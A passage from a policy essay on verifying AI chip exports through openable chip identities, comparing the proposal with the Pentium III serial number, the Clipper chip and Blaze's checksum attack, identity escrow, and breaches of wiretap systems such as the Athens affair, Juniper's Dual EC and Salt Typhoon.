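Intel promoted the number as a convenience. In a document it sent to computer makers that March, which The Register later published as *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (2000), Intel called the feature its first step in addressing the internet's security needs. It also said companies could use the number to keep track of their computers.

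According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*, Intel had said in January that the chip would by default send its number to websites that requested it to help verify a user. A website could then recognise a computer whatever name its user gave. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared the number to a Social Security number, which many American organisations use to identify people. "It will follow you through cyberspace," he said in the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*.

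Privacy groups announced a boycott, with a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Within hours, Intel said the number would stay off unless the user turned it on, which would require restarting the computer. The organisers were not satisfied, and one of them, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, began drafting a request for the Federal Trade Commission to recall the chip, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New computer chip*. Before the dispute ended, IBM and Dell shipped Pentium III machines with the number disabled. The Independent's *Network* quoted IBM as acknowledging "legitimate privacy concerns".

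The Chinese government objected too. In July, The Register (1999) relayed a *Guangming Daily* report that China's Ministry of Information Industry had warned of "hidden perils" in the Pentium III and Microsoft's Windows 98. The ministry told Chinese manufacturers to disable the serial number. Government computers with the chip were not to connect directly to the internet, according to an account posted by the Federation of American Scientists. An Intel spokesman told Tech Monitor that, as far as he knew, the company could still sell Pentium III systems to the Chinese government if the number was disabled.

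In April 2000 an Intel source said that the company had left the ID number out of its next processor, code-named Willamette. *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000) reported that Intel hoped to avoid another privacy campaign. Intel confirmed the decision in May but denied that privacy was a factor. The Register (2000) thought that a lack of interest from software companies had contributed. Both explanations are plausible, since few programs would rely on a number switched off in many machines.

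The end of the feature is therefore weak evidence that people will reject an identifier. The events of 1999 are stronger evidence. Although the number could not decrypt messages, Intel changed the default within hours of the boycott, and two of its large customers disabled the feature even though it cost them nothing to leave on. Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) reports that Intel also agreed to help computer makers turn it off during manufacturing.

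### Why AI chips are a different case

In *Intel's Processor ID*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier compared Intel's processor serial number with Clipper. He predicted that people with something to hide would get round it, while those who didn't know any better would lose their privacy. He reasoned that a website had to trust software on the user's computer to report the number, and anyone could alter that software to report a false one. He thought the number had one good use, tracking stolen processors, and complained that Intel had said it would not use it for that.

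The purpose of the Chip Security Act is to track diverted processors. Digital signatures also overcome Schneier's technical objection, because altered software can't produce a valid signature without the chip's private key. But they make an AI chip's identity harder to hide than the Pentium III's serial number. Users in 1999 could switch that number off, and Schneier expected hackers to publish programs that would randomise it.

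The buyers also differ. A home computer usually belonged to one person or family, so its number nearly identified a person. Someone might use it to connect a political comment made under a false name with a purchase made under a real one. Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties, a British civil-liberties group, listed the loss of such pseudonyms as a risk of the Pentium III number, but thought companies with many computers would benefit from easier record-keeping.

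A data centre is much closer to that second group. Its operator already needs to know which chip is which to replace faulty ones and bill customers. One chip may serve many customers in a month, so its identity points to the company that owns it rather than its users. Companies can also negotiate over who sees commercial information and demand compensation for a leak, which a household could hardly do with Intel.

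Most of the American campaign against the Pentium III is therefore of little relevance to AI chips, particularly if their identities are hidden from websites and ordinary verifiers. China's objection is much more relevant, because the ministry was protecting government agencies, banks and telecommunications companies, the kinds of organisation that now buy AI chips. Hiding a chip's identity from everyone except an American authority would not help a buyer who is mainly worried about that authority.

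### How far "only an identifier" holds

The description is accurate for one signature opened because of evidence of smuggling. Opening it tells the American government who bought the chip, which the government may already know from an honest exporter's paperwork. The new information is mostly about chips that are not at the location listed in their paperwork, which the system is meant to reveal.

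It is much less accurate for routine openings. In the example above, 400 opened signatures were enough to estimate the size of a data centre whose owner had never disclosed it. A government that kept the full register allowed by the Chip Security Act would not need to estimate. For an openable identity to remain only an identifier, the authority needs a limit on how many signatures it can open for any one owner, and a rule about when it can open them. With a limit of five or ten, it could still trace a suspicious chip but would learn almost nothing about how many others the owner had.

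## Whether a chip can enforce access against its owner

Limiting how many signatures an authority may open protects the owner, but the authority also worries that an owner with something to hide will make sure an opened signature reveals nothing. Clipper's designers faced the same problem, because investigators might want to hear the calls of the person who held the chip. They designed the receiving chip to decrypt a call only after it received a valid access field, the 128-bit package containing an encrypted copy of the session key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that the validity test was weak, because about one in 65,536 random fields passed it while containing nothing investigators could use.

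### What the receiving chip could check

Blaze got his test equipment from the NSA. After agency officials visited Bell Labs, they invited him to their headquarters, and he went home with samples of Tessera, a prototype encryption card for laptops. Its Capstone chip included all of Clipper's functions. As Blaze recalled in 2011, the officials asked only that he try it out and perhaps find interesting uses for it, and they agreed that he could publish his results. The card was much easier to study than a Clipper telephone would have been, because he could plug it into a computer and write his own software to query the chip.

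In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) worked out how the chip checked an access field. A receiving chip could remove the outer layer of encryption, but it had neither the sender's unit key nor an independent record of the sender's serial number. It therefore could not verify the serial number or the encrypted session key inside, and relied entirely on the 16-bit checksum.

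The checksum was otherwise quite well designed. It depended on the session key, the starting value and the rest of the field, so the card rejected a field from an earlier session. The card also rejected a field if Blaze changed any one of its 128 bits. Nobody could calculate the right checksum for a false field without the family key, which was locked inside the chips.

However, a user could guess a false field that would pass the check. Decrypting a random 128-bit string with the family key produces more random bits, and a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so one random string in 65,536 would have the right checksum. The sender could test guesses on their own chip, which had the same checking function as the receiver's. Once it accepted a string, the receiving chip would too, and the two devices could communicate with the full strength of Skipjack. Investigators who decrypted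 the false field would find a correct checksum but a meaningless serial number and key.

According to Blaze, Ken Shirriff was apparently the first to suspect this, in an internet posting in January 1994. Blaze confirmed it by building a file-encryption program that used false fields. Apart from a background delay of 30 to 50 minutes, the program worked exactly like one that followed the rules.

Two users who had both altered their software did not need to search for a false access field. Each could have their own chip generate a field and accept it, without sending one to the other. Blaze thought this would be the hardest kind of evasion to prevent, but less of a threat to the programme, because these users could communicate privately only with each other. Someone who searched for a false field could communicate with any ordinary Clipper user.

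### Why the government said 28 minutes

Blaze's card took about 38 milliseconds to test each guess:

```
65,536 guesses × 0.038 seconds = 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes
2,490 seconds ÷ 60 cards       = about 42 seconds
```

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released on 2 June 1994, gave a different figure. It quoted Blaze's draft of 20 May as saying that the search took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a telephone call. Blaze's colleague Steve Bellovin posted a summary of the draft the same day, *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (Bellovin, 1994), which attributed the 28 minutes to 2^15 guesses, or 32,768, at about 50 milliseconds each. The published paper reported less time per guess but twice as many guesses.

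The larger number of guesses is right because the family key hid the checksum, so users could not work through a list of the 65,536 possibilities. With a list, they would have found the correct one about halfway through, on average. Instead, each random string was a fresh draw with the same 1-in-65,536 chance, like rolling a die until it shows a six, which takes six rolls on average. At the published speed, half of all searches would finish within about 29 minutes, which is close to the 28-minute figure only by coincidence. Longer searches raise the average to 42 minutes, and about one in twenty would take more than two hours.

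### Why the checksum was so short

Each extra bit of checksum would have doubled the search. At 38 milliseconds a guess, the average times would have been:

| Checksum | Average guesses | One card | 60 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (as built) | 65,536 | 42 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 5.2 years | 1 month |
| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | 22 billion years | 370 million years |

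A 32-bit checksum might not have been enough for long. Blaze expected that someone with direct access to the chip could search several orders of magnitude faster than someone using a card connected through a slow interface. A thousandfold speedup would cut a five-year search to about two days.

The designers had no room for a longer checksum because the encrypted session key took up 80 of the 128 bits and the serial number another 32, leaving 16. According to a technical fact sheet from NIST (1994), an early design had a 25-bit serial number, which provided too few numbers for several manufacturers. NIST also reported that companies had at first opposed any checksum, because an error on the line could spoil a field that had to arrive intact. They accepted one on condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The 25-bit serial number would have left 23 bits for the checksum, and a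 search on one card would have taken nearly four days.

Blaze suggested several ways to make room for a longer checksum. A 192-bit field could have held an 80-bit checksum, but manufacturers would have had to redesign the chips and the products that used them. Alternatively, the field could have contained only 64 bits of the encrypted session key, leaving investigators to find the other 16 by trying at most 65,536 possibilities. Blaze thought this would take a few seconds with proper equipment. A user trying to forge the field would have faced a 32-bit search.

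Slowing the test down would have helped less. If each test took two seconds, legitimate calls would take noticeably longer to start, but a user with 60 cards could still find a false field that passed in about 36 minutes. Blaze also considered making a chip disable itself after too many bad fields, but pointed out that an enemy could then disable chips by adding noise to the line.

### The official reply

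NIST did not dispute the finding. In its June statement, it said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the access feature, but argued that such a user would choose something easier, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. In the later fact sheet, NIST added that the NSA had already put safeguards against this kind of search into the production version of the card. Denning told The New York Times that she did not think the flaw undermined Clipper (Markoff, 1994, *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*).

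AT&T, which sold the Clipper telephone and employed Blaze, told CyberWire Dispatch (1994) that he had found a weakness in the card, not in the telephone, because users could reach the access field only on the card. The search was impractical for phone users, as Blaze wrote. But the phone's chip used an access field with the same 16-bit checksum, so the phone's protection came from its sealed box and users' unwillingness to wait 42 minutes for the search.

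NIST's reply was weaker for email and stored files. It emphasised the time and trouble evasion would take, but one programmer could do most of the work for everyone else. Blaze expected people to distribute modified software over the internet, as they already did with copied programs and tools for pirating cable television. Anyone could then install it and let the computer search in the background.

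NIST was right about easier methods, but the point was awkward for Clipper's defenders, because even a perfect checksum would not have helped against a criminal who encrypted a message twice. Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, told Markoff that the government was relying on most criminals not to bother. His example was Oliver North, the White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, who was careful about security but forgot that backup tapes held copies of his email.

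### A longer checksum would not have been enough

Frankel and Yung used two real Clipper chips at the laboratories of GTE, a telephone company, to test their method of copying an innocent user's access field onto another message. Unlike the random bits that Blaze's search produced, a copied field would pass a checksum of any length, because it was a genuine field from another user.

They also strengthened Blaze's finding about two users who cooperate. In Blaze's version, a wiretap would show that the users had sent no access field. In theirs, the users sent a field that looked correct, so investigators would not notice a problem until they failed to decrypt the call. A chip that shut itself down after too many bad fields would not stop these users, because they never sent a bad one.

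Frankel and Yung suggested tying each session key to the identities of both devices, so that a field taken from one conversation would not work in another. To stop users who cooperated with each other, the chips would also have had to authenticate the messages and both parties. This would have taken a lot of computing time. Two users could still have encrypted their messages with another cipher first, and Frankel and Yung said that nothing could be done about that.

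### A flaw that exposed nobody's messages

Blaze's discovery let Clipper users escape wiretaps, but it did not help anyone listen in. People who cite it today often get this backwards. Blaze wrote that none of his methods would "permit an attacker to discover the contents of encrypted traffic", and NIST quoted that passage in Clipper's defence. He added that a false field in one sense made users safer, because it removed the copy of the session key that somebody might otherwise steal.

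Newspapers reported this correctly at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Finds Flaw in Touted 'Clipper Chip'* explained that a skilled user could encode messages so that even the government could not read them. Three decades later, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrongly wrote that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Nvidia wrote, more vaguely, that the flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. This is defensible if those parties were Clipper's own users, since a user did have to alter some software to evade a wiretap. But Nvidia was warning about hackers and hostile governments, and most readers would take it to mean that outsiders could attack the chip.

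The mistake matters because it affects which claims the example can support. Blaze's finding is evidence that owners can defeat a control built into their own equipment. This fits the Center's other argument, that smugglers could fake the results of location checks. It does not support the claim that a location check would let intruders into a data centre. That claim needs other evidence, such as the risk of someone stealing the keys from the escrow agents, which Blaze's experiments did not test.

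### Proving that an identity can be opened

Clipper's receiving chip could not check the encrypted session key because the system used the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt it. A chip that could check the session key could also have read it. With public-key cryptography, a chip can instead encrypt its identity with the opening authority's public key and prove to anyone that it has done so correctly, without revealing the identity.

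Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank called this idea escrowed identity in *Identity Escrow* (1997). Kilian had earlier exposed the weakness in Micali's method of splitting keys. The version of the paper presented in 1998 gives the example of an automated car park. The owner normally needs to know only that each driver has permission to enter, but if someone commits a murder there, the police may have good reason to find out who came in. Each driver therefore proves at the gate that they have a valid pass, and leaves an encrypted identity that only an escrow agent can open. The gate also checks a proof that the agent will be able to open it.

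The encryption can be illustrated with the same small numbers as Micali's shares. The prime is 23, the base is 5, the authority's public key is 18 and its private key is 12. Suppose a chip has the identity number 17:

```
The chip picks a random power:  3
It sends:                       5^3         leaves remainder 10
                                17 × 18^3   leaves remainder 14

The authority calculates:       10^12       leaves remainder 13
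It looks for the number that,
multiplied by 13, leaves 14:    17
```

Next time, the chip might pick 5 instead of 3 and send 20 and 5. With realistically large numbers, an observer without the private key cannot tell that both pairs came from the same chip.

A dishonest chip could send 10 and 6 instead. The authority would then get the identity number 4, which might belong to someone else's chip or to none. This would be equivalent to Blaze's randomly generated access field, so the verifier needs a proof that the encrypted number is the sender's.

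Kilian and Petrank used a group signature scheme by Jan Camenisch and Markus Stadler for this. When a member joins the group, an issuer certifies the member's secret. For an AI chip, the issuer would probably be the manufacturer. The signature proves that the signer has a certified secret and that the encrypted identity belongs to the same secret.

In these proofs, the signer commits to some random values and then answers an unpredictable challenge. A signer who meets both conditions can answer every challenge, but a cheat can prepare for only one. A cheat can keep trying, as Blaze's software did, but modern schemes typically use challenges at least 128 bits long. With 128-bit challenges, a billion machines each making a billion attempts a second would take about 11 trillion years, on average, to succeed.

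Kilian and Petrank recommended that each signed message include the time and the verifier's name, so that nobody could reuse the signature later or with another verifier. In their preferred scheme, even the issuer and the escrow agent working together could not forge a member's signature, so they could not frame a chip's owner. Kilian and Petrank admitted that their security arguments were informal. Cryptographers have since published schemes with formal proofs.

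The method is now fairly ordinary cryptography. *SP2UBI* (2026) proposes it for car insurance based on driving data, so that a manager could identify a car in a case of fraud.

Enforcement depends on the verifier's incentives as well as the mathematics. Kilian and Petrank observed that in ordinary key escrow, both people on a call can only lose by obeying the rules. A Clipper user who received a false access field had no reason to complain, so only the chip enforced the rules. The owner of a car park, by contrast, wants to know that the police could identify a driver, and will turn away anyone whose proof fails. The operator of a server that checks the location of exported chips would have the same interest as the car park owner. A cloud customer who only wants to know that a rented chip is genuine would not, and might accept a signature without checking whether anyone could open it to identify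 the chip.

### Chips that never answer

A proof applies only to the signatures that a chip produces. A Clipper chip that received no access field would not decrypt the call, but an AI chip that does not respond to a location check can go on training models.

A chip's failure to respond is a particular problem early in its life. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that a timed location check can't begin until the chip is installed and connected to a network. It can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, when shell companies often pass chips on. A deadline for the first response would reveal missing chips, but by then they might have been in China for weeks.

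The inspector also needs a list of the chips that should answer in order to notice a missing one. Some will not answer because they have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, which would be about nine a year at a site with 2,000 chips. If 100 stopped answering in the same month, ordinary failures would be unlikely to explain it. A smuggler who removed one every few weeks could still blame faults, unless the inspector asked to see the broken chips.

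Physical inspections can help, though people can deceive inspectors too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers. Asking for a digital signature would have exposed the dummies, since a server that doesn't work can't sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment is operational and mention asking a powered-on chip for an attestation as a stronger but slower test.

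Regulators could force chips to respond by requiring them to renew a licence to run, as in the RAND proposal. This would enforce access the way Clipper did, by making noncompliant devices of little use. But it would also give the regulator the power to disable chips, which supporters of location checks say they are not asking for.

### Chips that move after answering

A valid signature shows where a chip was when it signed. If inspectors check chips every day, an owner can send some away just after Monday's check and have almost a day before anyone notices. Checking more often shortens this head start but doesn't stop the chips from leaving.

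Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send specific chips, chosen at random, to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner has secretly sold 50 of 1,000 chips and the inspector asks for 20, the chance that at least one is missing is nearly two in three. The owner could get few chips back from another country in time. The owner might send a replica or a different chip with a false label, so the office would have to test what it received. The scheme also needs a register of chips by serial number and owner, which openable identities were supposed to make less necessary.

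The timing method also has weaknesses. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use unusually fast network connections to make a distant chip seem closer, or take control of a landmark server and falsify its measurements. An inspector can guard against the fast connections by assuming that signals travel as fast as physics allows, but this makes the permitted area larger.

### Keys taken out of the chip

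All of these checks work only if the private key is still inside the chip. An owner who has extracted the key can leave it on an ordinary computer at the approved site and send the chip anywhere. The computer will answer on time with a valid proof. If the authority opens the signature, it will identify the correct chip but won't detect that the chip has left the site. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue for checking a chip's location remotely.

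*πCreds* (2026) reports that researchers have shown extraction to be practical on existing attestation hardware. Manufacturers designed this hardware mostly for cloud customers, who want protection from other customers and from software that the cloud company runs, but usually trust the company not to take the machine apart. *πCreds* notes that manufacturers do not promise to resist physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about AI models, also excludes physical attacks and swapped GPUs from the threats it covers. Under export controls, by contrast, the government distrusts the person holding the chip, who may have months to work on it in private.

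A stolen key does less damage if it works for only one chip. A smuggler hiding 500 missing chips would then need 500 keys, provided the inspector could detect a key being used twice in one round of checks. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check need not be impossible to evade, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive. The check would remain useful if extracting each key cost more than smugglers earn per chip, but it would be almost worthless if extraction were cheap.

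A flaw in AI chips would also be much harder to repair than the flaw in Clipper's checksum. The NSA could change the Tessera card before it went into general production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes the problems of securing AI chips as "severe" and "unsolved", and warns that a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

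## Whether the power to open can be kept from others

Someone who extracts the key from one AI chip can hide only that chip's location, but someone who steals the opening key could identify every chip in the group. Cryptographers have argued since Clipper about whether a government can keep such a key to itself, and their two best-known reports on the question are pessimistic.

### Two warnings from cryptographers

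By 1997 Clipper was defunct, but the US government was still using export rules to promote escrow under a newer name, key recovery. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and nine colleagues (1997), including Matt Blaze, Bruce Schneier and Whitfield Diffie, based their analysis on what governments wanted every scheme to do, rather than on the details of particular schemes. Governments wanted to obtain keys without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within two hours of asking. They also wanted access to both live communications and stored files, and for nearly everyone in the world to use such systems.

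Much of the risk comes from the two-hour limit. Before releasing a key, an agent must check that the request comes from a real investigator, that the court order is genuine and still in force, and that the key belongs to the right person. The agent must then recover the key, send it securely and record what happened. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might make such requests. An agent who doubted a request would have little time to investigate it, so Abelson and colleagues thought that agents would inevitably release some keys to impostors.

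A store of keys is also worth more to a thief than any single user's key, so it could justify an attack that would otherwise be too expensive. Splitting each key between two agents reduces this risk but at least doubles the agents' costs. Investigators must still combine the parts quickly, and the place where they do so becomes another target. The people who run the system could also be bribed or blackmailed, or their own government could order them to spy for domestic companies.

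Users can't help catch such abuses. An employee usually knows when their company recovers a lost key, but covert access removes the key owner's vigilance, which Abelson and colleagues called "the first line of defense".

Recovery also gives up forward secrecy, the property that stealing a phone's current keys doesn't expose its earlier conversations. Telephones can have this property if they discard each session key after the call. But if the government must be able to decrypt a recording later, some key that unlocks it has to be kept, and a thief might find that key years after the call.

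All eleven researchers returned to the subject in 2015 with four new colleagues, after the FBI and others had renewed their calls for access. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) concluded that compulsory access would do more damage than it would have twenty years earlier. Developers would have to give up forward secrecy, which had become good practice. Millions of apps and services now worked across borders, so a new requirement would probably create flaws that were hard to find. They also asked how anyone would govern the system once many countries demanded access. They wanted policymakers to insist on a concrete technical proposal before taking the demand seriously.

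In 1997, Abelson and colleagues argued mostly from what a key recovery system would be required to do, and did not name an escrow agent who had lost or sold a key. Their main example was Clipper, in which researchers had found several flaws since 1993. They used it to support the view that any recovery system probably contains weaknesses that let outsiders read data. The flaws that Blaze and others published don't show this, since they mostly helped users escape a wiretap, but they do show that even the NSA made mistakes when it designed an escrow system. Of the figures for scale, the 17,000 agencies existed, but the thousands of recovery agents were a forecast about a worldwide system that nobody built.

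Clipper provides no evidence about the theft of escrowed keys either. There is no public record of anyone stealing keys from the two escrow agents, but a thief would have gained very little. Few people used the telephones, and as of September 1994 the agents had not released a single operational key. Nvidia's warning that escrow created central targets was therefore plausible but untested.

### Judging a proposal by what it asks for

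The best reply to the cryptographers is to accept most of their reasoning but change the requirements, because much of the danger they describe comes from making access fast, secret and large-scale. An authority that could wait a week for an answer, and needed only a few answers a month, could protect its key much better than an agency that had to respond within two hours.

Companies already guard other dangerous keys. A thief who obtained a chipmaker's firmware-signing key could write malicious software that the company's chips would accept. The industry tolerates this risk because it needs firmware updates. Certification authorities, which vouch for public keys on the internet, also hold valuable keys. Abelson and colleagues did not object to those, because the direct damage from a theft is forged certificates, whereas a thief who robs a recovery agent may be able to read every customer's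 data. The theft of an opening key for chip identities would expose secrets about every owner in the group, but it would not expose data or allow forgery if the scheme follows Kilian and Petrank's design.

A committee of the US National Academies tried to make such comparisons more systematic. Its report, the National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), gives no verdict on whether government access can be safe. The committee instead wrote eight questions for judging any proposal. They cover:

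- whether investigators would get access on the scale, and with the speed and reliability, that they want;
- how the proposal would affect the security of the data or devices concerned, and security more widely;
- its effects on privacy, civil liberties and human rights;
- its effects on commerce and innovation;
- what it would cost, and who would pay;
- whether it fits existing law and the government's other priorities;
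- what would happen internationally;
- whether anyone could evaluate and oversee it properly.

The committee heard three technical proposals and used them to test its questions, though reviewing them was not part of its job. Under its approach, escrow could be a bad idea for telephones and a reasonable one for chips, because the answers to the first two questions could differ. But nobody can answer those questions for openable chip identities until someone works out a full design, so supporters can't yet satisfy the committee or meet the cryptographers' demand for a concrete proposal.

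### The Greek wiretaps

Other access systems have been used much more than Clipper, and intruders have abused some of them. On 10 March 2005 the prime minister of Greece learned that somebody was tapping his mobile phone. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reports that the eavesdroppers had also tapped the phones of the mayor of Athens and at least 100 other prominent people, including an employee of the US embassy. All were customers of Vodafone Greece.

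Investigators found rogue software in Vodafone's telephone exchanges. Modern exchanges have a lawful-interception function, which copies a suspect's calls to the police. The rogue software used this function without leaving the records that a legal wiretap would. Vodafone had not bought the program for managing legal wiretaps, but an upgrade had installed the underlying function. The tapping began in 2004 and was discovered only after the rogue software interfered with some text messages.

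Prevelakis and Spinellis could not tell whether the intruders broke in from outside or had help from an employee. In July 2007 The Register reported that police had made no arrests and that speculation centred on foreign intelligence agencies, mostly the NSA. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy in Athens.

In a blog post, *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis (2007) described how two veterans of the Clipper debate reacted to the case. Blaze thought it showed that interception functions attract abuse. Steve Bellovin agreed but also stressed logging and proper procedures, both of which Spinellis had found severely lacking. Better records might have exposed the taps within days, so bad management was partly to blame.

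The exchange handled calls in a form it could copy, and any software in control of it could start copying them, so the intruders did not need to steal an escrowed key. An openable identity would resist this attack, because someone who took over the server that checks chips' locations would find only encrypted identities and would still need the opening key. The case more closely resembles location checks that use ordinary attestations, where the server can see which chip is answering. It also suggests that an access function needs guarding even in countries or products where no authority uses it.

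### The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks sells equipment that encrypts traffic between offices, and the US government was among its customers. In December 2015 the company announced it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen firewalls. Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues worked out what had happened by comparing dozens of versions of the software (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018).

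In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC, the NSA-designed random-number generator that many cryptographers suspect the agency weakened. Dual EC relies on a public constant that has a corresponding secret number. Anyone who knows the secret number and sees a little of the generator's output can predict the rest, including the values that produce encryption keys. Juniper used its own constant instead of the official one. It has never explained how it chose the constant, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone knew the secret number.

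In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced the constant, presumably with one whose secret number the intruder knew. Juniper then distributed the altered software to its customers for more than three years. Checkoway and colleagues compared the change to swapping an escrow key, because it transferred the power to decrypt to someone else. The output looked as random as before, so customers had no way to notice the change. The amount of traffic the intruder decrypted is unknown. Checkoway and colleagues could not identify the intruder, although later press reports blamed a group linked to the Chinese government.

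Juniper did not describe Dual EC as a means of government access, and there may never have been an authorised key holder, so the comparison with escrow is only about how the mechanism worked. The case still shows a danger that was not emphasised in the 1997 argument about stolen keys. Even perfect protection of the original secret would not have helped, because the intruder never needed it.

Replacing the opening key in an AI chip would be harder to hide. The verifier checks a proof that the chip encrypted its identity with the authority's genuine public key, so an intruder would also have to alter the verifier's copy of that key. If the authority tested the system from time to time, it would then find that it could no longer open signatures, whereas Juniper's customers had no comparable check.

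But an intruder might leave the opening key alone and tamper with the chip's random-number generator. In the earlier example with small numbers, a chip hid its identity, 17, by picking the random power 3 and sending 10 and 14. The authority's public key was 18. Someone who could predict the 3 would not need the private key:

```
Predicted random power:         3
Calculate:                      18^3   leaves remainder 13
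Look for the number that,
multiplied by 13, leaves 14:    17
```

The chip's proof would still be valid and the authority could still open the signature, so neither the verifier nor the authority would notice anything wrong. Designers of openable identities therefore have to protect the random-number generator in every chip as carefully as the opening key. Checkoway and colleagues argued that anyone proposing an access system should have to show that nobody could subvert it the way the intruder subverted ScreenOS.

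### Salt Typhoon and the FBI's surveillance network

The largest known intrusions into wiretap systems are recent. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mainly in government or politics. They also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. According to TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns*, the systems they compromised included the companies' lawful-intercept (wiretap) systems, which let them see whom the government was monitoring.

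Salt Typhoon is the name that security companies use for the group. Estimates of its reach have grown:

| Date of account | Known extent |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | "Multiple" telecommunications companies |
| August 2025 | At least 200 companies targeted in 80 countries since 2019 |
| August 2026 | Hundreds of companies compromised |
| November 2026 | At least nine major American telecommunications and broadband providers breached |

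The last figure is narrower because it counts only large American carriers. It comes from *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), which names Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among the victims. Sources also differ on the August 2025 figure. The Independent's *Salt Typhoon hacks declared national security crisis* refers to 200 companies of any nationality, while SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) describes all 200 as American.

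The hackers reached lawful-intercept systems, among others, but there is little public evidence that they got in through them. Fortune (2024) reported that officials first suspected the hackers were after surveillance programmes, but later thought they wanted broad access to Americans' information. Gallagher describes a 2022 report, commissioned by CISA and withheld for four years, that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks generally. The hackers might therefore have stolen call records even if no carrier had ever installed a wiretap system, but they could not then have learned from the carriers which people the government was watching.

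T-Mobile escaped with little damage. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how the company's security chief and three colleagues searched for months, found a compromised system in a data centre in Washington state, and cut its cable.

The FBI's own surveillance network was breached too. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reports that the bureau began investigating unusual activity on 17 February 2026 and that the Justice Department classified the breach as a "major incident" on 23 March. The notice to Congress did not name a culprit or describe what the intruder took. According to Security Magazine, the system held pen-register results, which include no conversations but could reveal whom the FBI was investigating.

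In December, The New York Times reported that hackers probably tied to China were behind several recent intrusions into American government networks, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers used an advanced AI hacking tool, according to Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026), which quoted the newspaper's report. Any estimate of how safely a government could store chip records has to allow for attackers with such tools.

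The FBI breach is the closest parallel to a leak of chip identities, because in both cases the intruder gets names and connections instead of content. An authority's list of opened signatures would be sensitive for the same reason as the pen-register results, since a smuggler who saw it would know which chips had attracted suspicion.

These intrusions are better evidence about the security of a register of chips than about that of an opening key. Carriers' wiretap systems and the FBI's network are connected computers that staff use every day. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a register of every exported chip, which would need regular updates from many companies and would probably run on similar machines. An opening key could be kept on a computer that had never been connected to a network. The manufacturer's sales records would stay online in either case, but a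 thief with only those records could not link a hidden signature to a particular chip.

### What rare use would change

American wiretaps and pen registers together averaged about 30 a day in 1992. Tracing smuggled chips might require far fewer requests. If investigators had 100 suspicious cases a year and opened ten signatures in each, the key holders could meet once a month and handle about 83 of the year's 1,000 openings each time. A smuggled data-centre chip will probably stay in use for years, so a delay of a week or two would usually do little harm, whereas a drug dealer's call is useful to the police for only a few hours.

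| Source of risk | Escrowed telephone keys | Chip identities, if openings are rare |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly officials need an answer | Within two hours, day or night | Days or weeks |
| Who may ask | Thousands of police forces | Perhaps one agency |
| Whether the owner can know | No, or the tap would be useless | Yes, after an investigation ends |
| What a thief could do with one stolen key | Read one device's calls, under Clipper | Identify every chip in a group |

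Abelson and colleagues noted that a key becomes more exposed each time an agent has to use it, so using keys less often reduces their exposure. If only one agency made requests, the key holders could also get to know its officials and take time to question an odd request. They could tell a chip's owner about an opening some months later, which would restore the check that covert wiretaps remove.

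The holders also wouldn't need to assemble the key. Abelson and colleagues worried that rejoining a divided key would create another target, as it did in Clipper's decrypt processor. With the small numbers used earlier, two trustees held the shares 3 and 9 of the private key 12. To open the signature that began with 10, the authority had to raise 10 to the power 12, which leaves a remainder of 13. The trustees can do this separately:

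```
First trustee      10^3     leaves remainder 11
Second trustee     10^9     leaves remainder 20
Combined           11 × 20  leaves remainder 13
```

Each trustee hands over a result but keeps its share of the key. The complete key never exists on any machine, so a thief would have to steal both trustees' shares.

An offline computer isn't perfectly safe, because somebody has to carry signatures in and identities out, and a corrupt employee or an infected disk could get past the guards. Rare use also makes faults harder to notice, so the trustees would need to open test signatures from chips whose identities they already knew.

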